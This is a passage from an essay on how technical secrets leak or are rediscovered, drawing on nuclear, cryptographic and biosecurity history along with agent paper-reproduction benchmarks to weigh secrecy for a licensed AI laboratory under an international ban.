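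Buying equipment does not always work so well. Iraq began a nuclear weapons program in the mid-1970s, collected the open literature thoroughly and bought specialized machinery from companies in several Western countries, but it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie attributes this partly to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Manufacturers built the necessary skill into PCR machines because thousands of laboratories wanted to buy them. There is no comparable market for bomb-making equipment, but there is a very large one for tools that make AI development easier.

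A missing skill can also turn out to be a single missing fact. Iran's enrichment program lost many centrifuges before its engineers found out why. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the fast-spinning machines. Finding the cause probably took weeks, but anyone who is told about it can avoid the mistake immediately.

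### Paying weapons scientists to stay

If skill travels mainly with people, governments can try to keep those people where they are. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its nuclear weapons scientists lost their jobs, and Western governments feared they would sell their expertise. The United States included them in its Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which also helped secure weapons and nuclear material. The program paid senior scientists to do peaceful research, helped open the closed cities where many of them lived, and arranged partnerships with Western companies.

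By 2007 the re-employment projects had made slow progress, according to Carrigan, yet the mass exodus to hostile states had never happened. Many scientists did emigrate, but to the West. Carrigan suggests that low demand, rather than the grants, kept them from going to hostile states. Countries that build nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear power, and then bring them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites while the United States was paying Russian scientists not to leave.

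Nobody knows how many scientists would have left without the money, and even one can be useful. Dennis notes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make specialized electronics. Still, Carrigan's evidence suggests that a country should pay as much attention to people who come to learn as to those who might leave. That would be awkward for an AI consortium with many member states, since each would want to send researchers to the licensed laboratory and might expect them to return.

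### How much of AI research is tacit

AI research probably depends less on tacit knowledge than laser building does, because its methods are computer programs. Running a program takes no special manual skill, and a good copy will usually work on any suitable machine. But someone still has to choose the data and settings, notice when a training run is going wrong, and decide which experiments are worth running.

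Published papers often leave out what a reader needs to reproduce the work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that one long-running effort reproduced only 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. Some of the missing information was explicit knowledge, such as code, data or a setting that the authors forgot to mention.

Researchers now give the same task to AI agents, systems that can plan a long piece of work and write and run the code for it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. Each agent received a paper and had to write all the code without seeing the original. The researchers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge checked the results against 8,316 requirements, giving partial credit. The researchers had written these requirements with the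 papers' original authors, who also had to supply clarifications missing from the papers.

The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent, while people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. So even trained people with the paper and the authors' clarifications were far from finished in that time. OpenAI has since used a ten-paper version to test whether its models could help improve AI itself (*GPT-5.2-Codex system card*).

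RECLAIM, published in September 2026, bears more directly on how useful a document is. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from a 2025 conference by how much their authors had released. They chose one result from each paper in advance, and an agent succeeded only if it obtained that result within a set tolerance.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
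|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

The rows cover different papers, so harder tasks may explain part of the drop. The agents' frequent failures when they had everything are more striking. On an older test, CORE-Bench, recent models rerun released code almost perfectly, but that test includes only papers whose code was known to reproduce the published results. In RECLAIM, the agents had to set up the software and fix whatever broke.

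The agents' failures look like those of inexperienced researchers. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts also tended to end early, using on average only 29 percent of the available computing time. Supervisors teach students to check early and keep going, but papers usually leave this advice out. The stronger agents made several of the common mistakes less often. RECLAIM tested only four models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it probably understates what the best agents can do.

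In other tests in 2026, agents did most of a task without finishing it. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes an agent that often completed 60 to 70 percent of the steps in a research task but still failed overall. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including sciences other than machine learning. In October, the best of ten agent systems earned 59 percent in partial credit but fully reproduced only 14 percent of the tasks. The agents often built plausible models and ran the right kind of simulation, but they were weakest at checking whether the results held up.

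If an agent does two-thirds of the work, a small team of outsiders with modest experience might manage the rest without having to find someone who has done it all before. As agents improve, a leaked description of a method will be worth more to people who could not have used it without one.

AI systems also change how skill spreads. Human skill spreads slowly because each person has to learn it anew. A trained model's skills are stored in its weights. Nobody can read them there as a set of instructions, but anyone who has the file can copy them all at once. Collins has argued that machines lack an important kind of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of his 2010 book. Even if he is right, this may not protect a laboratory's secrets, because an agent that can easily try fifty versions of a method and measure the results has less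 need of an expert's feel for which one will work.

The cost of trying an idea depends on the size of the experiment. RECLAIM allowed at most 96 hours on a single H100 chip, or the equivalent, for each paper. At the chip's peak speed that is about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less than the limit of 10^24 that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. Under that limit, outsiders could legally use agents to test leaked ideas on this scale. But they could not afford many failed attempts at a large training run, or easily hide them. Experience of large runs is therefore probably the tacit knowledge that is hardest for an agent to replace.

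The licensed laboratory, however, would have that experience, and it would probably use agents of its own. If it trained them on its code, internal discussions and records of failed runs, their weights would hold some of its researchers' judgment. A thief who copied the weights could take the kind of experience that, in the nuclear programs, spread only when people moved.

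## Independent rediscovery: how long a secret lasts when nobody leaks it

It is hard to measure how long independent rediscovery takes, but for a few results in cryptography, historians know the dates of both the secret discovery and the independent public one. The public discoveries came three to sixteen years later.

### Two secrets in cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. By the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage all the keys they needed. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for a way to avoid sharing keys because everyone thought it was impossible. He worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and thought so too until he came across a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company. It described a system in which the recipient added noise to the line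 and then subtracted it, so that an eavesdropper heard only the noisy version. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared key. In bed one night, Ellis proved in a few minutes that people could, in principle, exchange coded messages without one too. He wrote up the proof in a secret report in January 1970.

Ellis was weak in number theory and left colleagues to find a practical method, which Clifford Cocks did in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, M, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can do this, but reversing it requires P and Q, which are very hard to recover from N if the primes are large enough. A couple of months later, Malcolm Williamson found a different method, and afterwards a simpler one that lets two people agree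 on a key.

Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea in 1976. In November of that year they described the simpler of Williamson's two methods almost exactly. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT circulated a third method, which became famous as RSA. It raises M to a power that the recipient can choose, and Cocks's method is the special case where that power is N.

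The general idea had therefore stayed secret for a little over six years, and the first practical method for less than three and a half. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* notes that GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its staff had been first. For the twenty years before that, the secrecy mostly hid who had made the discovery.

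The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. This method attacks a cipher by comparing what it does to pairs of slightly different messages. A team at IBM knew about it by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, to resist it. The cipher was public, but Coppersmith, who had been on the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team kept the reasons for its design secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), because they would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

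Outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a cipher other than IBM's. In 1989 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of IBM's cipher without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon applied it to a family of ciphers in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. By then the IBM team had known about it for about sixteen years.

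Coppersmith does not say why it took so long. One likely reason is that very few people outside governments and large companies were studying ciphers in 1974. Public work on RSA and similar methods helped create the academic field whose researchers later found differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders also had little evidence that such a method existed. IBM was hiding a strength in the cipher, and although outsiders noticed the secrecy, many suspected a deliberate weakness.

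These intervals may overstate or understate how long other secrets last. They end when someone published, and a foreign intelligence agency could have found differential cryptanalysis years earlier and kept quiet, as IBM did. On the other hand, historians can only study secrets that eventually came out, so any still kept after fifty years are missing from the sample.

### Three physicists and a library

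The Livermore weapons laboratory once tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources alone. The secret project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the term American officials used in the early 1960s for the unknown country they worried would build nuclear weapons next. The National Security Archive (2025) has pieced together an account of the experiment from heavily censored documents.

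Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

Dobson and Selden had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon. The two men then spent months briefing officials before they learned from a Livermore weapons designer that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

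The team was not typical, however. Their supervisor ranked them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they could use Livermore's computers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) adds that when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real government would have had to do the experiment itself. The three also built nothing, so they never faced the manufacturing problems that delayed Britain and Pakistan, and the laboratory estimated that most of the cost of such a program would come from producing plutonium. Their work shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy was doing little to protect the basic design, but it shows much less about how soon a country could have had a bomb.

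### Knowing that something is possible

Dobson later told an interviewer that the team's big advantage over the wartime physicists was that "we knew it could work". Knowing that matters most when people are deciding whether to start and when to give up. A researcher who does not know whether a problem has a solution must consider stopping after every failure. Once the researcher knows that someone else has solved it, a failure only means that the method was wrong. Money and colleagues also become easier to get, so more people look for a solution.

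Ellis gained this advantage from the Bell report even though it gave him nothing he could use in a cipher. The report only showed him that his reason for not looking was mistaken, and he had his proof soon afterwards. Even with that proof, GCHQ needed nearly four years to find a practical method.

Outsiders can learn that something is possible from very little evidence. Flerov had no access to the secret American program, but he correctly concluded that it existed because fission papers had disappeared from American journals. He had already sent Kurchatov pages of calculations in support of a bomb, and after failing to persuade his colleagues to restart nuclear research, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The letter may have had no effect. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Peierls, in The New York Review of Books, doubts that it would have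 been enough without the intelligence arriving from Britain.

Peierls unintentionally contributed to another rediscovery. Before the secrecy began, he published a paper on how to calculate the amount of material a chain reaction needs. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used it to show the British government that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian explains that two Soviet physicists, Zeldovich and Khariton, started from the same paper and came to a similar conclusion, but the German invasion kept them from publishing their work in 1941. People who have read the same papers tend to ask the same next question, so a restricted program that begins after years of open research, as a licensed AI laboratory would, starts with many outsiders only a step or two behind.

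### How far outsiders lag in AI

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. The company explained in general terms that it had rewarded the model for reasoning its way to good answers, but it kept the details secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download.

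The secret lasted longer than four months, since OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it had a product to release. DeepSeek reproduced the general approach quickly, but R1 was worse than o1 at some tasks, and matching o1's results took much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months.

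Several groups now measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. They take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many tests and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

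How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, by the group that runs WeirdML, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public tests therefore seem to make open models look better than they are. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers do not always run the models well.

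None of these figures measures rediscovery alone. Developers of open models also read published papers, hire people from rival companies and use distillation. Many have fewer chips than the leading companies, so they may understand a method long before they can use it at full scale. The gap also leaves out models that companies have not released. It is best read as a rough estimate of how long a lead lasts when many well-funded groups are trying to close it by every available means. Companies of similar strength can reach the same result at almost the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when each separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, according to their joint statement of December 2026.

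### The Navier–Stokes dispute

When a secret result turns up elsewhere, it can be very hard to tell whether someone there rediscovered it or learned of it. A dispute over one of the most famous problems in mathematics shows why.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether the equations can break down by predicting infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster privately, had just proved a similar result for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They too had used a smooth outside force. AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, had helped them.

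Buckmaster says that news of their progress reached OpenAI before the company began its own work. In a public statement quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he wrote that their approach was unusual and that "almost nobody else I know of was working on it". He called the news that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force "a bright red flag". The two mathematicians had also put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether the company had trained its model on those drafts and got no answer, but he does not claim to know that OpenAI used their work.

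OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also says that a rumor started the effort. On September 1, the company heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. Separate groups of AI agents tried to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and that they can break down, including in the version with an outside force. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 had a proof 88 hours after the effort began.

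OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Live Science, the company has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the model could have learned from the pair's earlier drafts but not from the most important ones, because their breakthrough came in August.

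The similarity could be innocent. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing this approach. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and one of the official versions of the problem allows an outside force. A system that tried every version with enormous computing power might well have found the same approach. Someone who had heard which approach was promising would also have found it, only sooner. The finished proof might look the same either way, because a hint about where to look doesn't leave evidence as a copied mistake can.

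The rumor was also wrong, at least as OpenAI understood it. The company thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes and learned otherwise only after finishing its own proof. A false report that a problem had been solved was therefore enough to prompt a successful attempt on it.

A licensed laboratory would often face the same uncertainty. If an outside developer began using one of its methods, investigators would want to know whether a spy had passed it on or outsiders had worked it out themselves. The developer would be breaking the law, so it would be unlikely to publish a timeline of its work.

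### An illustration: adding leaks and rediscovery together

A simple calculation shows when preventing leaks is worth the effort. Suppose that outsiders rediscover a finding an average of r times a year and that it leaks an average of k times a year, with both happening at random and independently. The chance that it is still secret after t years is then e^(−(r+k)t), and it stays secret for an average of 1/(r+k) years.

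| Rediscovery rate per year (r) | Average wait if k = 0.5 | Average wait if k = 0.1 | Average wait with no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (many outsiders searching) | 0.67 years | 0.91 years | 1 year |
| 0.05 (very few searching) | 1.8 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |

In the first row, cutting leaks by four-fifths makes the secret last about three months longer, and even perfect security adds only four months in total, because someone outside would soon find the answer anyway. In the second row, the same four-fifths cut adds nearly five years. Preventing leaks therefore helps most when research outside has almost stopped. This is one reason secrecy may help a licensed laboratory under a ban more than it helps an AI company today, whose rivals are all working on the same problems.

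An average wait of 6.7 years can be misleading, because a given finding still has about a 14 percent chance of getting out in the first year. A laboratory with twenty such findings should expect two or three to get out by then. The rate r would also change over time. A rumor or a new product can raise it suddenly, and it tends to rise as computers get cheaper and related work accumulates.

### What a ban would do to the rate of rediscovery

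The only estimate of how far a ban would reduce r comes from Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher, of MIRI, expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would leave and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

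If research effort were cut to between 1 and 10 percent of today's level and rediscovery fell in proportion, an r of 1 would become between 0.01 and 0.1. The 0.05 in the table comes from this range. The average wait would then be between five and nine years with leaks at 0.1 a year, and two years at most with leaks at 0.5. An idea that outsiders would now find in four months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, has an r of about 3. After the same cut, rediscovery alone would take between 3 and 33 years on average.

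But discovery may not fall in proportion to effort. A secret government program with good researchers could account for most of the remaining effort and be far more productive than its share of that effort suggests. The outsiders who stop first might be the ones who contributed least. On the other hand, people working in secret cannot easily share results and would have trouble testing ideas on large numbers of chips. Scher notes that some of the most important improvements behave differently in small experiments than in large ones.

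AI systems could raise r again. Scher estimates that the people who can now advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to monitor. An AI system that could do their work would remove that limit, because anyone with the weights and enough chips could run many copies. If a ban cut the number of outside researchers to 5 percent of its former level, but AI made each remaining researcher twenty times as productive, the rate of rediscovery would return to what it was before the ban.

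Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies wrote a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, read the letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating this research. The Navier–Stokes effort gives some idea of how fast agents can work once they have a promising target. But mathematics suits them unusually well because they can check a proof on a computer, while an idea for training AI usually has to be tested on chips.

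Inspectors would therefore mainly need to control chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, because they could run both AI researchers and their experiments. He suggests that governments restrict which models known chips may run and monitor those models for forbidden research. Inspectors would have to cover nearly all the relevant chips, since a capable model can run on relatively few. They could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. These checks would not prevent a rediscovery, but they would stop the discoverer from using the method on the biggest monitored clusters.

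The timing of a ban also matters. If open-weight models are already good at AI research when the ban begins, people all over the world will have copies that no government could recall.

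## Controlling publication: voluntary silence, review and partial release

How soon outsiders rediscover a result depends partly on what they can read. Scientists and governments have often tried to control this without making the information secret by law, by persuading authors to hold papers back or by publishing only some of what they know. These arrangements have worked best when few people could do the research and when the restrictions were in place before the main result came out.

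### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

In early 1939, physicists wanted to know how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Neutrons can split other nuclei, so if each split released enough of them, a chain reaction might follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that only two groups were doing this experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Both assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on it, so Szilard had a better chance of keeping the answer secret than he knew.

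Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so the date of receipt would protect their credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, first answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi eventually agreed to follow the majority, and two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington also promised to cooperate.

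Joliot refused to join the agreement. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributed his refusal to a single letter that an American journal had printed before everyone had joined. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. His group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that an unprecedented pact would hold, because as far as they knew its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi might have persuaded them, but he had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. The French published their count of the neutrons in April, and that month German physicists alerted their government to the possible uses of uranium.

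A second attempt succeeded a year later, after war had begun in Europe. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and he usually circulated them to a small group of physicists and then told the editors the group's decision. No law required anyone to take part. Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", though there were soon few papers to review because most American physicists had joined secret war work. By then Germany had occupied France, and two of Joliot's closest collaborators had escaped to Britain and joined its secret program.

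The longest delays lasted about five years. APS News (2024) describes two papers on the discovery of plutonium that scientists at Berkeley sent to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941. The journal printed them in 1946, after the physicist Edward Condon agreed with its editor that further delay would only interfere with research. The scientists kept their priority, and two of the discoverers later won a Nobel Prize, so Szilard's idea of dating a paper without printing it worked, at least for them.

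In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and Columbia kept the measurement secret. German physicists measured impure graphite the following winter, got a misleading result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figure, if published, might have alerted them to the mistake. Historians disagree about how much difference publication would have made, because the German army also thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

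Secrecy did less to protect the idea that a reactor could make a new element for use in a bomb. The American physicist Louis Turner worked this out in the spring of 1940 and agreed not to publish it. By July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had reached much the same conclusion in Berlin. He needed only a good understanding of published papers, whereas checking the graphite took careful experiments.

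Outsiders could also see that physicists had all stopped writing about the same subject, which was harder to hide than the results themselves. TIME reported during the war that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. Flerov had drawn his own conclusion from the same silence.

### The Smyth Report

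After Hiroshima, the US government had to decide how much to tell the public about the bomb. General Groves had already asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, to write its history, and Smyth had finished before the first bomb test. President Truman approved the report's release, and the Army issued it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

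Groves wanted the report partly because he would have to justify the project's enormous cost, according to a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy (Inference, 2021). He was also concerned about security, because thousands of scientists were about to go home, where reporters, students and colleagues would question them. The report gave them a clear limit, since they could discuss what was in it and nothing else. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

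Smyth wrote mainly about the physics, much of which scientists already knew or could work out. He left out implosion and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. But he discussed at length the factories that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and according to the review in Inference, his real revelation was how hard these materials were to produce.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin argues that the Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers because it showed how the whole American project fitted together. The Soviet leadership could let only a few senior people read the stolen documents, but it could give a published book to anyone, and it printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. An engineer who had been told about only one part of the Soviet program could learn what the other parts were for and which methods the Americans had thought worth building on a large scale.

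Soviet editors also compared the American editions. An early printing mentioned an unexpected effect that had nearly kept the big plutonium reactors from running. The publisher of the later edition left the remark out, and the Russian translators put it back. Readers who already have the earlier version of a document can infer from such a deletion that the missing fact matters.

Gordin explains convincingly how the report helped, though nobody can say how much time it saved. The leaders of the Soviet program already had better information from Fuchs and Hall. Groves could not have imposed complete silence, because people would have talked. At the University of Pennsylvania, William Stephens and eight young colleagues who opposed scientific secrecy began a series of seminars on the bomb in the fall of 1945. They started from Smyth's report, filled in what they could from their own knowledge,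 and had a book manuscript by early 1946 (Physics Today, 2012). The War Department objected, but the book came out in 1948.

Implosion stayed officially secret until 1951, when the government needed to discuss it at the trial of Julius Rosenberg. By then the Soviet Union, the country this secrecy was meant to stop, had tested an implosion bomb. Its spies had passed on the design by mid-1945, more than five years before the American public learned of it.

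### The NSA and the cryptographers

The physicists of 1940 shared an enemy and mostly agreed about the danger, but academic cryptographers in 1977 had no common enemy and no such agreement. They wanted to protect the privacy of ordinary computer users, and many suspected that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, wanted codes to be weak.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that published many cryptographers' papers. He warned that publishing or presenting work on cryptography could break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for a time, although *Scientific American* had already described the method and thousands of readers had asked for a copy. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Martin Hellman but worried about his students, so he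 presented the students' papers himself at a conference that October.

The threat was weaker than it sounded. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional. That year the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two inventors, but withdrew them after protests. Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, then tried to negotiate.

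The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a committee of cryptographers, mathematicians and lawyers, with a representative from the NSA. In 1981 the committee recommended that authors send manuscripts to the agency before publication. The NSA could suggest changes or ask an author to withhold a paper, and a panel could hear disputes, but the author was free to publish anyway. George Davida, a committee member who had received one of the two secrecy orders, dissented. He thought that review would discourage research and that the agency had not shown that publication was harmful.

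Many authors sent in their papers, and the NSA asked for few changes. The agency probably got an early look at new work, which may have been useful, but the reviews did not noticeably slow the field. Public researchers found differential cryptanalysis within a decade. Anyone who disagreed with the NSA could also ignore it. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Reviewers already had copies, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

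The NSA had started too late to control the publication of cryptographic research. The central idea of public-key cryptography was in print by 1976, and anyone with a mathematical education could build on it without special equipment. By 1981 there were too many such people, in too many countries, for a voluntary agreement with American authors to work.

The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open research accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. It advised the government to guard a few narrow areas closely and leave the rest unrestricted. President Reagan largely accepted this advice in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research remain unrestricted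 "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify the work if national security requires control. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive.

The directive protects universities from informal pressure, because officials who want to stop a paper normally have to classify the research. It has little bearing on most of today's frontier AI research, since it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes proprietary research. AI companies pay for most of their own work and can choose whether to publish it.

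### Two influenza papers

Under NSDD-189, the US government had no good way to handle a paper that seemed too dangerous to print in full but that it did not want to classify. It faced this problem in 2011.

Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health funded both projects. Fouchier and Kawaoka sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and in December 2011 the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

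The board could only advise. The journals were willing to cut the details if the government found a way to give them to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognize a dangerous strain in the wild. Officials found no way to do this. They would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and keep the text secret, even though it was not classified and might be obtainable under freedom-of-information law.

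In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, many of them influenza researchers, supported full publication. The American board met again in March and reviewed revised manuscripts with clearer explanations of the risks and benefits. It now voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request for redaction had delayed publication of the details by about half a year.

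Redacting the two papers would have protected less than it seemed to, even if the board had not changed its mind. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference in September 2011, so other scientists knew it was achievable, and colleagues and reviewers had already seen both papers. The board saw the work only after it was finished. Influenza researchers had more effect when they agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, because the pause lasted about a year and delayed results that nobody yet had.

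US policy has since concentrated on the experiments themselves. From 2012 federal agencies had to review certain risky projects they funded, and from 2017 the health department had to review some proposals before funding them. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind and told officials to replace a broader 2024 policy with a stricter one. Researchers who break the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. A funding agency can act before anyone knows the results, but it has much less influence over research it doesn't fund.

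### What AI companies publish

OpenAI tried a partial release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper on how the model worked and released a small version, but withheld the full model and the training data and code. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

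In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained on about $50,000 worth of rented computing. The GPT-2 paper contained almost everything they needed. GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version of a published design, trained on more text, so once OpenAI had shown that this worked, the next step was obvious. OpenAI's nine-month delay did give researchers time to study how people might misuse such a model, but by 2019 a great many people could have built one.

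AI companies now disclose much less about their work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish papers and could hold "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Some researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release results that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

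A six-month embargo is slightly longer than the average lead that Epoch AI has measured for closed models over open ones this year. It lets a company use an idea before its rivals read about it, but would do little to keep a dangerous idea out of circulation. The company's managers also decide what to withhold, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the reason is safety or profit.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now say little about how they build their best models but publish many of the models' discoveries. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with a Claude model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other works against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affects any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without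 putting anyone at risk.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

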